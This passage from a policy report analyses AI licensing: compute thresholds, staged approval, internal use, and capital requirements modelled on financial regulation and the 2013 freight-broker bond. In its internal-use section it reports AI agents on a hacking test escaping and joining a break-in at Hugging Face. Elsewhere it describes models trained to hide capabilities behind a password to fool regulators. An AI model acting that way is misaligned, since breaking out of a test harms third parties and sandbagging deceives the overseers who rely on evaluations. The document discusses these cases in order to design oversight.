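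This threshold is low. A hundred chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would reach it, yet they would need more than three years to perform the 10^25 operations at which ControlAI would require a training licence. A low threshold makes it harder to spread a large training run over many small data centres, but it also covers universities and ordinary companies that could never train a frontier model on their own machines. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required reports only from clusters with a thousand times the threshold capacity, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for government approval of frontier models.

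*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews earlier arguments for using cloud providers as a checkpoint. Egan and Heim proposed that the American government require cloud providers to carry out know-your-customer checks, and other researchers would also have them keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules. Under a licensing system, a provider would only have to check that a developer's licence was in force before accepting a large order. Similarly, a clearing house, which guarantees trades on a financial market, deals directly only with its members.

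However, the providers are not neutral. Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and build frontier models, so they would sometimes be checking a rival's licence. A developer that owned its data centres would have no outside provider to check its licence. The chip seller could ask for a licence before selling, but would not know what the buyer later did with the chips or who bought them second-hand.

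A developer could also split a training run between two providers, so that neither received an order large enough to question. To make this harder, *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator license orders near the threshold. Developers could also spread the work over many small sites, but Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. A start-up could evade a low threshold fairly cheaply, but only a very rich firm could evade the threshold in the American state laws.

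*Beyond Training* cites an argument by Alexander that highly capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make controls on computing power partly obsolete because people can run them without going through a few large cloud providers. A small firm that adapts such a model may need so little computing power that nobody asks for its licence. Cloud providers could monitor how customers use finished models as well as how they train them, but that would require monitoring individual queries, which intrudes much further on users' privacy.

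### The training run

*Certified Safe* describes how an imaginary Federal AI Administration could approve a model in stages, following the steps by which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use, and must apply for a Training Authorization if the total exceeds 10^26 operations. In the application, it describes the model and the training data, sets out a timetable, predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, and explains its safety measures and the security of its sites. None of this concerns the developer's finances, so proof of capital or insurance would be an addition to the plan.

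During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model against its predictions. If the model is much more capable than predicted, the regulator can demand stronger security or pause the run. Meanwhile, the developer and the regulator agree on what the developer must prove before release and which tests would prove it. The developer runs these tests after training, and the regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of them. If the results satisfy the regulator, it issues a Model Deployment Card, which lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal. The regulator can still inspect the developer afterwards and suspend or withdraw the approval.

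The power to pause a run is another reason to want developers to hold cash reserves. A developer has to keep paying for chips and staff during a pause. If it has little cash, it will press hard for permission to resume, and the regulator will know that a refusal could bankrupt it. A developer with enough capital to cover a few idle months could afford to wait for the regulator to finish its work.

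A developer could avoid the whole process by reporting less computing power than it used. *Certified Safe* rates this problem "shallow", meaning a regulator can readily solve it, because few data centres can handle such large runs and the spending is hard to hide. The threshold also gradually becomes less effective as developers find more efficient methods and can reach the same capabilities with less computing power. *Certified Safe* rates this problem "deep", meaning the scheme can't succeed without much more work on it. One model from late 2023 had 7 billion weights and outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

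A threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, its leading model of 2025. That is below the threshold in *Certified Safe*, although the plan lets the regulator make exceptions for unusual models. GPT-5 would have needed ControlAI's training licence, which requires applicants to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous. *Certified Safe* took its threshold from Executive Order 14110, which ceased to apply in January 2025. Neither plan's threshold should be taken as its author's current view.

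*Certified Safe* also allows for a gradual start, in which the regulator at first approves only releases, then also requires approval before training once models become more likely targets for theft. This would suit a new agency with few staff, but in its first years the agency would have no authority over what companies did with unreleased models.

### Use inside the company

ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill joined in a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the company did not intend to release the model behind the break-in. OpenAI had kept that model for internal research, so a regulator that checked licences only at public release would have had no reason to examine it. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026)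 reports that OpenAI itself did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

A separate licence for internal use might also have come too late. A developer has to run a model to test it, and these agents escaped during a test. The permission to train a model would therefore have to include conditions on how to isolate it.

Existing rules are weak on developers' internal use of their own models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this to the regulation of ordinary products, in which duties begin when a product reaches the market. Regulators can observe a model that the public uses, but they see little of what a model does inside a company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use at all.

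*Certified Safe* would require approval for internal use, as for any other use. A model used only by trusted employees might face fewer requirements, for example on bias, than one for the public. But the paper calls covert internal use a "deep" problem, because a developer could copy a model as soon as the supervised run ended and give it to its engineers. Developers would be most tempted to do this when the model was most valuable. Inspectors might not find the copy, so the plan relies partly on employees to report it and suggests that the law protect and reward those who do.

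### Release, published weights and selected customers

Public release is the easiest step for a regulator to observe, since a company can't sell a model to millions of people in secret. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer could still cheat by submitting one model for approval and releasing another, or by training a model to act less capable than it is unless someone enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar with software that reduced its cars' emissions only in laboratory tests. It fitted the software to 11 million vehicles and misled regulators about the results until an employee told them the truth in 2015. A regulator would need to confirm that the model it tested is the same one that customers use, and the techniques for doing so are still immature.

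Publishing the weights is different from other kinds of release because nobody can undo it. A regulator could withdraw the licence the next day, but people would keep their copies, and many would know how to remove the safeguards. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager thought publishing the weights of less advanced models was a public good, but wanted much more restraint at the frontier. A developer could evade a ban by publishing through a foreign partner, or by guarding the weights so poorly that someone leaked them. After publication, the developer could do little to limit the damage. An insurer would have to set its premium beforehand, for a model that neither it nor the developer could switch off once the weights were public.

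ControlAI's application licence would also cover firms that build products on a licensed model. These firms would have to declare what they would use the model for and in which sectors, and the regulator would automatically approve applications that closely resembled existing ones. ControlAI wants to stop developers from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use. But a very large number of small firms would need a licence. *Beyond Training* cites a case for starting with voluntary guidance for such firms and binding duties for the developers that supply them. A financial requirement designed for frontier developers would make little sense for a company that uses their models to summarise medical records.

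The most selective form of access is for functions too dangerous for general release but useful to some customers, such as finding flaws in software so that its owners can repair them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that company safety frameworks and compute thresholds set out what developers must do as models become more capable, but barely address who may obtain those capabilities. The paper proposes tiers of access based on the same thresholds and tests.

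The American government already imposed such limits informally on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman's complaint about "the government picking the customers". A licence could meet this objection if the regulator published the conditions customers must satisfy and left the choice to the developer, which would then be held responsible for any mistakes. Even with careful selection, an approved customer could share its access or have its password stolen, and a jailbreak could unlock the dangerous functions in the public version.

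### When to check the money

Suppose a start-up with no revenue raises $500 million to train its first frontier model, and a licence requires it to hold $100 million in capital. If the regulator checks before training, the start-up can spend at most $400 million on the model unless it raises more. This is a real burden, because investors must fund the reserve before they know whether the model will work. But Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected the computing power for a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer that can pay for it, even without revenue, can probably also raise a reserve worth a modest share of that cost.

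If the regulator checks only at release, the start-up may already have spent $450 million. It then has $50 million left and can't legally sell its model until it raises another $50 million. Investors may supply the money if the model is good. If they refuse, the firm's main asset is a model it can't sell, and it will be tempted to use the model internally or pass it to a buyer in a country without such a rule. It will also be running out of money to guard the weights, which a reserve for an orderly shutdown should prevent.

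One advantage of a check at release is that the developer has tested the model by then, so the regulator and any insurer can judge better what harm it might do. Before training they have only predictions, such as those in a Training Authorization. The regulator could therefore require a sum at the start to cover theft, accidents during testing and the cost of closing down, and raise it at release if the tests revealed greater dangers. The reassessments in Weil's insurance plan would serve the same purpose.

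The start-up would have to hold the $100 million throughout training and internal use, and report its financial position regularly. If the regulator checked only once, before training, the start-up could show it the money one day and spend it on chips the next. Cloud providers could help enforce this requirement without examining developers' accounts. If a developer's capital fell below the minimum, the regulator would suspend the licence and the provider would refuse any new training run. The provider would still have to supply enough computing power for the developer to protect its models and serve existing customers while it raised money or shut down.

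The regulator would also have to decide whether the financial requirement applies to the firm or to each model. Anderljung and colleagues note that a government can license either the activity or the company that carries it out. Safety conditions fit better in a licence for the activity, because two models from one developer can pose very different risks, but a financial requirement fits better in a licence for the company, because victims sue the company and it can spend each dollar only once. If every model had its own licence and the developer counted the same $100 million towards all of them, the money required for one model would have to cover claims from five if the developer had five models.

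A developer would need a company licence before its first large training run. Revenue alone would then be a poor basis for setting the financial requirement, because a start-up would have none at that stage. New York and Illinois would not count a start-up without revenue as a large frontier developer, even if it trained a model with far more than 10^26 operations.

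## How do financial regulators scale capital for brokers and payment firms?

Financial regulators set a fixed minimum of capital for each kind of business, based first on what the firm does and especially on whether it holds customers' money. If a firm holds large balances or takes large risks, its requirement is usually a percentage of those balances or risks instead. Regulators rarely base the requirement on revenue. None of the AI laws and bills described earlier contains a schedule of capital requirements like this, so the rules for brokers, futures firms, investment firms and money transmitters can serve only as precedents.

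### Securities brokers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires every securities broker to hold a minimum amount of net capital, which is its liquid assets minus its liabilities, after deductions for assets that may lose value. The SEC's *Adoption of Uniform Net Capital Rule and an Alternative Net Capital Requirement* (1975) made an earlier form of this requirement, Rule 15c3-1, uniform and added a second test that certain brokers could choose. In *Net Capital and Crypto*, the lawyer Jeffrey Dinwoodie (2025) explains that the rule should leave a failing broker with enough liquid assets to close in an orderly way and move its customers' assets to another broker, without the cost and delay of a formal liquidation.

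A broker starts the calculation with its net worth under ordinary accounting rules and subtracts whatever it could not readily turn into cash, such as offices and furniture. It then takes a "haircut", a percentage deduction, from the remaining investments, because their prices might fall before it could sell them. Dinwoodie gives haircuts of 15% for shares that trade in a ready market, 20% for commodities and 100% for securities the broker cannot legally sell to the public. The haircut for US Treasury bonds ranges from 0% to 6%, depending on how soon they mature, according to Mondaq's *Two Steps Forward For Broker-Dealers Holding Payment Stablecoins*.

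Suppose a broker has $2 million in cash, $4 million in shares, a $3 million office building and a $1 million unsecured loan to a sister company, and owes $3 million. Its net worth is $7 million. The building and the loan do not count toward net capital, which leaves $3 million. The 15% haircut on the shares removes another $600,000, so the broker's net capital is $2.4 million, about a third of its net worth.

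This calculation would deduct far more from an AI developer's capital, because chips, data centres and model weights would count for little or nothing. A developer with billions of dollars of equipment could therefore fail to meet a modest requirement. The deduction makes sense if the money has to pay staff during a shutdown, but less sense if it is for victims, who could wait for a court to sell the equipment.

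The size of a haircut depends partly on regulators' judgement, which has changed considerably for crypto assets. In 2024 the SEC wrote that crypto assets that are not securities would receive a 100% deduction. Its staff has since accepted the 20% commodity haircut for bitcoin and ether, according to FINRA's *Net Capital*, and in February 2026 it accepted 2% for payment stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. A broker with $100 of these stablecoins can now count $98 toward its capital, whereas a cautious broker used to count nothing. More changes may follow, as *SEC Notifies White House Of Broker Crypto Rule Proposal* (Corso, 2026) reported in November that the SEC had a new proposal on brokers' financial duties for crypto assets. The government has not published the proposal's text, according to CoinGape's *White House Reviews SEC Proposal to Ease Regulatory Requirements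 for Crypto Brokers*.

The net capital a broker needs depends first on the kind of business it does. The table gives the main fixed minimums from *SEA Rule 15c3-1 and Related Interpretations* (2025), an annotated text of the rule from FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers.

| What the broker does | Minimum net capital |
|---|---|
| Never handles customers' money or securities | $5,000 |
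| Sells mutual funds and passes the money on promptly | $25,000 |
| Introduces customers to another broker, and receives their securities but does not hold them | $50,000 |
| Makes more than ten trades a year for its own investment account | $100,000 |
| Holds customers' money or securities | $250,000 |
| Acts as a prime broker, which holds the positions that professional investors trade through other brokers | $1.5 million |

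The SEC (1992) based these classes on the nature of a broker's business and its contact with customers' money or securities, not on its revenue. A broker that earned $100 million a year in fees for arranging private share sales, and never handled the buyers' money, would be in the $5,000 class. A broker that earned $1 million a year and kept a few customers' cash would be in the $250,000 class.

The boundaries between the classes are strict, so a small administrative mistake can raise a broker's minimum fiftyfold. If a broker with a $5,000 minimum receives a cheque made out to itself for a dividend in a customer's account, its minimum rises to $250,000, even if the customer never asked for the arrangement. The same happens if it takes part in a share offering that depends on a condition, such as a minimum number of buyers, and fails to have an independent bank hold the investors' money until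 the condition is met.

A broker may need more than the fixed minimum, because under the basic test its debts may not exceed 15 times its net capital, or eight times during its first twelve months. The broker in the example, with debts of $3 million, would need $375,000 in its first year and $200,000 after that. If it held customers' assets, it would need $250,000 after the first year, because the fixed minimum would then be the higher figure. The SEC thus requires almost twice as much capital per dollar of debt from new brokers as from established ones, whereas in proposals for AI, the question is usually whether start-ups should have lighter duties.

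Larger brokers can choose an alternative test, under which they must hold capital of at least $250,000 or 2% of their customer debit balances, whichever is greater. These balances are mainly loans from the broker to customers for buying securities. The broker can fund the loans with other customers' cash, and must keep any customer cash it doesn't use this way in a special bank account. The 2% is a cushion in case some borrowers fail to repay. It exceeds the $250,000 minimum once debit balances pass $12.5 million, and a broker with $40 billion of debit balances needs $800 million. The SEC's *Net Capital Requirements for Brokers and Dealers* (1982) lowered the percentage to its current level.

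A market maker, which stands ready to buy and sell particular securities, must hold $2,500 in capital for each security in which it makes a market, or $1,000 if the security is worth $5 or less. This part of the rule requires at most $1 million, which a firm reaches with 400 of the more expensive securities.

The largest firms can ask the SEC for permission to replace the standard haircuts with their own risk models. Those that get it must keep at least $1 billion of net capital and at least $5 billion of "tentative" net capital, which is the figure before deductions for market and credit risk. They must also tell the SEC the same day if the tentative figure falls below $6 billion. The SEC evidently does not trust a firm's estimate of its own risk unless the firm holds a very large reserve. A regulator of AI developers would face the same difficulty, because developers carry out most of the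 safety tests on their own models.

A broker that combines its subsidiaries' accounts with its own must generally add their minimum capital requirements to its own. This prevents the group from counting the same money towards several requirements.

For brokers, thresholds based purely on size mostly govern paperwork. InvestmentNews' *SEC raises broker-dealer exemption threshold for Exchange Act risk assessment rules* (2026) describes a February 2026 order that expands an exemption from certain record-keeping and reporting duties to more brokers that do not carry customer accounts and have less than $1 billion in assets and less than $100 million in capital. A broker's capital class can also determine other duties. Brokers with a fixed capital minimum of $250,000 or more must start filing their annual reports in a machine-readable format in June 2027, two years before the rest.

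### Futures firms and their guarantors

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Traders deposit collateral, called margin, in case the price moves against them. A futures commission merchant takes their orders and holds the margin. An introducing broker finds customers and takes orders, but a merchant holds the money and positions.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) requires at least $1 million of capital from a futures commission merchant and $45,000 from an introducing broker. The CFTC's *Minimum Adjusted Net Capital Requirements for Futures Commission Merchants and Introducing Brokers* notes that introducing brokers do not hold customer funds. Under the full rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum financial requirements for futures commission merchants and introducing brokers*, a merchant's minimum rises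 to 8% of the total risk margin on the positions it carries for others, if that is more than $1 million. Risk margin is the collateral that exchanges and clearing houses require for those positions. A merchant with $5 billion of risk margin on those positions needs $400 million of capital.

The CFTC's *Minimum Financial and Related Reporting Requirements for Futures Commission Merchants* (2004) tied capital to risk by introducing a measure equal to 8% of the margin on customers' positions. The SEC's rule still contains a cruder measure for brokers that are also futures merchants, 4% of the customer funds they must keep separate from their own. Suppose two merchants each hold $1 billion of customer funds, but the first merchant's customers have cautious positions that need $200 million of margin, while the second's have risky ones that need $900 million. The 4% measure comes to $40 million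 for both merchants, while the 8% measure comes to $16 million for the first and $72 million for the second.

The CFTC can use such a measure because clearing houses already calculate margin, and a clearing house that sets it too low may lose its own money when a trader defaults. No outside body with money at stake calculates the risk of an AI model. An insurer might one day, but it would have far less data than a clearing house, which can observe price movements every day.

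Like the SEC, the CFTC counts mainly cash and other current assets toward a firm's capital. It also lets a firm count equipment and other fixed assets, up to the amount of long-term debt that they adequately secure. Under such a rule, an AI developer that bought $100 million of chips with a loan secured on the chips could therefore keep the same capital, at least while the chips kept their value. If it paid in cash instead, its capital would fall by $100 million, even though it would own the same chips with no debt.

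Futures firms need a legal permission called "registration", which is in substance a licence. To register, a firm must show the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory organisation, that it meets the financial requirement, and it must then keep meeting it at all times. A merchant that falls short must transfer all its customers' accounts and stop business immediately, though it may still trade to wind down its positions. If it can show at once that it is able to recover, the regulator may give it up to ten business days to do so. An authority for AI would need a similar exception for winding down.

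An introducing broker can avoid the $45,000 requirement altogether if a futures commission merchant guarantees its obligations. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out conditions for the guarantee:

- The merchant must not sign if it knows, or should know, that its own capital is below an early-warning level, or if the CFTC has brought certain proceedings against it.
- The broker can have only one guarantor at a time.
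- Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and sooner if both agree or one has good cause.
- The merchant stays liable for what happened while the agreement was in force.
- The broker must stop business when the agreement ends, unless it has filed a new guarantee or financial statements that show enough capital of its own, normally at least ten days earlier.

The arrangement lets a very small firm do business without setting aside capital, and it gives a larger firm a reason to supervise the small one. It also makes the small firm dependent on its guarantor. A merchant can give 30 days' notice that it is ending the guarantee, without giving a reason, and the broker then has about 20 days to find another guarantor or raise the capital. A broker that also deals in securities must still hold the net capital the SEC requires.

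The NFA has used firm size to set capital requirements for introducing brokers that operate without a guarantee. *Financial Requirements*, in a version that includes amendments up to December 2006, required a smaller broker to hold the largest of $45,000, $6,000 for each office, or $3,000 for each salesperson it sponsored. A broker with 20 salespeople would have needed at least $60,000. Staff are easy to count and hard to hide, but the number of researchers is a worse guide to an AI developer's risk than the number of salespeople is to a broker's.

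The CFTC's minimum rises from $1 million to $20 million for merchants that also deal in swaps, which are privately negotiated derivatives. If such a merchant has permission to use its own risk models, it must have $100 million of net capital before certain deductions and $20 million after them. These requirements follow the same principle as the SEC's $5 billion and $1 billion minimums, though the amounts are far smaller.

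### European investment firms

The EU used to apply bank capital rules to most firms that trade, manage investments or handle orders for clients. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2033 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) replaced those rules for all but the largest firms when it took effect in June 2021. The EU explains in the regulation's recitals that the bank rules followed international standards for large banking groups and only partly addressed the risks of investment firms. A typical investment firm takes no deposits and has no large portfolio of loans. Its clients are more likely to suffer because it mismanages their investments, loses their assets or closes suddenly.

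Regulators and lawyers usually divide the firms into three classes. Class 1 covers very large dealers, broadly those that trade for themselves or underwrite securities and have at least €15 billion in assets. These dealers still follow the bank rules. Class 3 covers small firms that pose little risk to others, and Class 2 covers all the rest.

A Class 2 firm must have capital equal to the highest of three amounts. The first is a permanent minimum of €75,000, €150,000 or €750,000, depending on what the firm has permission to do. The second is a quarter of its fixed overheads for the previous year, enough to pay for its offices and staff for about three months while it closes. The third is the K-factor requirement, a risk formula that adds up percentages of different parts of its business. The European Banking Authority's outline, *Investment Firms Regulation (IFR)*, groups these parts by whether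 the risk is to clients, the market or the firm itself.

For example, the formula requires capital equal to 0.02% of the assets that a firm manages for clients plus 0.4% of the client money that it keeps in separate accounts. A firm that manages €5 billion and keeps €1 billion of client money would need €1 million plus €4 million, or €5 million. If its yearly fixed overheads were €12 million, the overheads test would require only €3 million, so the higher figure of €5 million would apply. If the firm then lost half its clients, the formula's result would fall to €2.5 million. Its rent and salaries would fall more slowly, so the overheads test would keep the requirement at about €3 million. The firm would need the reserve most at this point, because losing clients makes it more likely to have to close.

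Class 3 firms are exempt from the risk formula and need only the higher of the other two amounts. To qualify, a firm must manage less than €1.2 billion, have a balance sheet below €100 million and earn less than €30 million a year from investment services. It must also hold no client money, safeguard no client assets and not trade for its own account. This is the clearest use of revenue in any of these rules, but eligibility also depends on what a firm does. A firm with five employees that holds any client money does not qualify, however little it earns.

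The European Union kept the bank rules on trading risk, partly in a simpler form, for investment firms that trade for their own account. Otherwise, a bank could have moved its trading into an investment firm to escape them. The EU also gave time to adjust to certain own-account traders whose contracts were guaranteed by larger clearing members. These firms could start with €250,000 of capital in June 2021 and add at least €100,000 a year for five years.

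### Money transmitters

A money transmitter sends payments or holds balances for its customers, for example in a payment app. Each American state licenses transmitters separately. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, worked with the industry on a model law that states can adopt. According to the CSBS's *Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA)*, 31 states have enacted it in full or in part, and firms licensed in at least one of them account for 99% of reported activity. States have adopted different parts of the law. Rhode Island, for example, adopted only the provisions on net worth and permissible investments, according to the CSBS's *MTMA Legislative Update* (2026).

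The model law has the smoothest sliding scale of the rules described here. Under Wisconsin's version, according to the state's Department of Financial Institutions, a money transmitter needs tangible net worth (which leaves out assets such as brand names) of 3% of its first $100 million in total assets, 2% of assets between $100 million and $1 billion, and 0.5% of anything above that. The minimum is $100,000. The rates work like income tax brackets, except that they fall as the firm grows.

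| Total assets | Required net worth | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | 10% |
| $50 million | $1.5 million | 3% |
| $1 billion | $21 million | 2.1% |
| $10 billion | $66 million | 0.66% |

The firm with $10 billion needs $66 million in net worth, made up of $3 million for the first bracket, $18 million for the second and $45 million for the remaining $9 billion. It has 200 times the assets of the $50 million firm but needs only 44 times the net worth. The requirement doesn't jump at the thresholds, so a firm gains nothing by staying just below one. Firms can, however, lower their combined requirement by merging. Ten firms with $1 billion each need $210 million between them, while a single firm with the same total assets needs $66 million.

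Two other requirements reduce the risk of the low net worth rate for the largest firms. A transmitter must hold safe, liquid investments that match the money it owes customers, and it must post a surety bond. If those investments are sound, net worth has to cover only fraud, operating losses and the cost of closing, which may not grow in proportion to the firm. If the investments are missing, $66 million would cover little of what a firm with $10 billion in assets owes its customers.

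State regulators also considered a scale that would not have favoured large firms. An options paper by the CSBS (2019) outlined new requirements to replace all three protections, leaving the details for later. In place of the net-worth requirement, a transmitter's tangible assets would have to equal 105% of its liabilities. A firm with $50 million of tangible assets would have needed about $2.4 million of net worth. One with $10 billion would have needed about $476 million, seven times what the model law's scale requires.

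The same paper proposed a schedule of surety bonds to cover customers' losses and the cost of winding up a failed firm. The bond would start at $100,000 for a firm with up to $5 million of activity and rise by $100,000 for each further $5 million. Above $45 million of activity it would stay at $1 million, though the regulator could require up to $7 million. A $1 million bond is 2% of activity for a firm that handles $50 million, but only 0.01% for one that handles $10 billion. If a legislature copied this schedule for AI, the requirement would be substantial for start-ups but negligible for the largest developers.

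### Customers' balances and outsiders' losses

All these rules depend first on what the firm does, and most then set required capital at the highest of several amounts. The percentages range from 0.02% to 8%, but they can't be used to rank the rules because each applies to a different base. The futures rule uses 8% of the collateral for risky positions, while the EU rule uses 0.4% of client money that should be safe in a separate account. An authority for AI therefore could not simply borrow a percentage without first choosing a base to apply it to.

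Financial regulators have an obvious base for scaling capital because the rules mainly protect money that customers have left with the firm. FINRA says the net capital rule is meant to protect customers and creditors from losses when a firm fails. A customer with $10,000 at a broker cannot normally lose more than $10,000 if the broker fails. The broker's books show the total of these balances, and most of the money is in separate accounts or backed by securities. Capital has to cover only the part that might be missing, so a few per cent can be enough.

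An AI developer mainly endangers people outside the firm. If an AI agent disables a hospital's computers, the hospital may have no contract with the developer, and its loss appears in nobody's accounts until it happens. A regulator also can't work out the maximum damage from the developer's books. Some financial rules cover losses beyond a firm's customers. The SEC has said it wants to protect other market participants too, and part of the EU's formula concerns risk to the market. But those losses come from trades and debts, which the regulator can add up in advance.

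The economics of liability still offers some support for a financial requirement in AI. Shavell's doubts about such requirements concerned firms that endanger their own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. AI could also harm people who are not the developer's customers and so cannot protect themselves this way. On this point at least, the case for making a firm hold money is stronger for AI developers than for brokers, though it is much harder to say how much AI developers should hold.

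The purpose of the EU's overheads test, which is to pay for an orderly closure, carries over fairly directly because an AI developer may also need one. The developer in the earlier example, which needed $30 million to close safely over six months, would have to set aside $15 million under the EU's three-month rule. A developer that takes prepayments from customers could also hold capital equal to a percentage of those balances, as a payment firm does.

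The other measures are a bad fit for the start-up in the earlier example, which raises $500 million and spends $450 million on its first frontier model. The start-up holds no customers' money. If it also had no debts, it would need $5,000 on the SEC's scale and $11 million on the money-transmitter scale before training. If it rented its computing power, the $450 million would leave its balance sheet as it was spent, and the money-transmitter requirement would fall to $1.5 million by the time the model was finished and able to do harm.

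## What happened when one minimum was applied to large and small firms alike?

If no measure of size or risk fits AI developers well, a legislature might require the same sum from all of them. Congress set a single sum for freight brokers in 2013, and within three months the number of licensed brokers had fallen by more than a third. A financial requirement exists partly to remove firms that cannot pay what they owe, so that fall does not show whether the change was a mistake. The requirement does damage if it also removes sound small firms, or if the remaining large firms can raise their prices. Evidence on whether such requirements reduce harm comes mainly from Texas, where a 2001 law made oil and gas producers insure against the damage they might leave behind.

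### How many freight brokers left

A freight broker finds a trucking company, or carrier, to move goods for a shipper. The shipper pays the broker, and the broker pays the carrier, often weeks after the delivery, so the carrier is in effect lending the broker money until then. Brokers must therefore have a surety bond or a trust fund that pays carriers and shippers if the broker does not. The required amount was $10,000 from the late 1970s until 1 October 2013, when it rose to $75,000 for every broker, whatever its size. Inflation would have raised it to between $30,000 and $40,000, so the new requirement was about twice the original in real terms.

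The same rule covered freight forwarders, which take charge of goods themselves and often combine several customers' shipments. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) licenses both kinds of firm, and FMCSA (2015) gave these counts of active licences:

| | September 2013 | December 2013 | December 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers | 21,375 | 13,839 | 15,471 |
| Freight forwarders | 2,351 | 925 | 1,208 |

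The number of brokers fell by 35% in three months, and the number of forwarders fell by 61%. A year later each group had regained about a fifth of its loss. The Association of Independent Property Brokers and Agents, which campaigned against the increase, put the loss at 9,800 firms. Official counts show a combined fall of about 9,000, but new firms were joining in the same months, so more than that must have left.

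Some of these firms had probably stopped working as brokers before the bond went up. In CCJ's *Thousands of brokers lose authority but is it due to bond increase*, the Transportation Intermediaries Association (TIA) attributed part of the fall to an outdated register that listed many licensed firms that did no business. TIA had supported the increase, so it had a reason to play down the damage. But Heavy Duty Trucking (2013) gives a similar account, describing many of the departing firms as companies that had never relied on brokerage as a major source of income and moved only a small percentage of the country's freight.

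The counts are harder to interpret because the same law also required carriers that occasionally passed loads on to other carriers to have a broker's licence and bond. Heavy Duty Trucking reported about 2,000 new brokers in 2013, many of them such carriers. Without these carriers, the number of brokers would have fallen more steeply. The Small Business in Transportation Coalition, a group that wanted the bond reduced, later argued that these carriers also explained most of the recovery and that the small brokers of 2013 had never come back. FMCSA dismissed this as unsupported but did not break the total down by type of firm in its reply.

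The industry later grew despite the higher bond. FMCSA's *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility* (2023) estimates that 429 brokers, or 1.3% of the total, had money drawn from their bond or trust fund in 2022. That implies about 33,000 brokers, about 50% more than before the bond increased. A trade press article, FreightWaves' *The $75,000 Bond and Truckers Left Holding The Bag* (2026), reports that more than 10,000 brokerages opened between January 2020 and November 2022, an increase of 47%, which would put the number at the start of 2020 close to its level in September 2013. It also reports that 8,000 closed in 2023, after the pandemic freight boom had ended. If those figures are right, an ordinary downturn removed about as many brokers as the higher bond had.

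### What the bond cost

Most brokers pay a surety a yearly premium instead of setting aside $75,000. FMCSA's *Amendments to Implement Certain Provisions of the Moving Ahead for Progress* (2013) put the cost of the new requirement at about $15.9 million a year for the industry, or roughly $670 for each broker and forwarder then active.

Firms paid very different amounts for the same cover. Werner Enterprises, one of the largest American trucking companies, told FMCSA that its premium had gone from $77 a year to $338. Sue Cuthbertson, a broker who could barely stay in business when her bond cost $900, now paid $3,500, ten times as much as Werner. A flat minimum therefore burdens small firms in two ways. The sum is larger in relation to their business, and the surety charges them more for each dollar of it, in this case 4.7% a year against less than 0.5%.

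Werner thought this was right, since a surety charges according to the strength of the firm it backs, and carriers may need protection from a firm that faces a high premium. That is plausible for some of these firms. But one company quoted another broker $3,500 and then, after the broker shopped around, $1,300. A gap that large looks more like bargaining than a careful estimate of risk.

Premiums later fell. FMCSA's *Registration and Financial Security Requirements for Brokers of Property and Freight Forwarders* (2021) quotes a coalition of trucking groups that put the average below $2,000 a year. The president of the National Association of Small Trucking Companies, whose members mostly run fewer than 20 trucks, had feared the bond would be too expensive for small brokers but said this "did not come to pass". His evidence came from helping new members find bonds in a calmer market, so it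 reveals little about the brokers who lost their licences in 2013.

### Whether unpaid claims and fraud fell

The old $10,000 bond paid too little. TIA cited an American Trucking Associations study in which it satisfied only 13% of carriers' claims against brokers. FMCSA estimates that 18% of the brokers whose security is drawn on in a year may face total claims above the new $75,000 limit, so the bond would cover all claims against the other 82%.

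The 13% and 82% figures cannot show whether the share of claims paid in full rose, because the first counts claims and the second counts brokers. A broker that has used up its bond usually has far more unpaid carriers than one that has not. FreightWaves describes a trucker who was the forty-seventh claimant on a single bond and received $312. A fair test would need the same count before and after 2013. Ten years later, FMCSA still had too little data to put a value on the benefits of enforcing the bond more strictly.

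Sureties also appear to pay out little compared with what the requirement costs. JW Surety Bonds, which sells the bonds, estimated that sureties would pay $3.2 million to $3.5 million in claims against freight brokers in 2020, about a fifth of the $15.9 million that FMCSA had expected the requirement to cost each year. FMCSA's figures for 2022 suggest a higher payout, since the bonds and trust funds of 77 brokers (18% of 429) would alone come to $5.8 million if all were exhausted, but many more brokers were also paying premiums by then.

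Payouts don't reflect the claims that bonds prevent. A surety examines a broker's finances before it writes a bond and turns some applicants away, and a broker that wants to keep its bond has a reason to pay its bills. The sureties' trade association said this screening is just as important as handling claims. The screening may well be worth more to carriers than the payouts, but FMCSA's estimates don't measure it.

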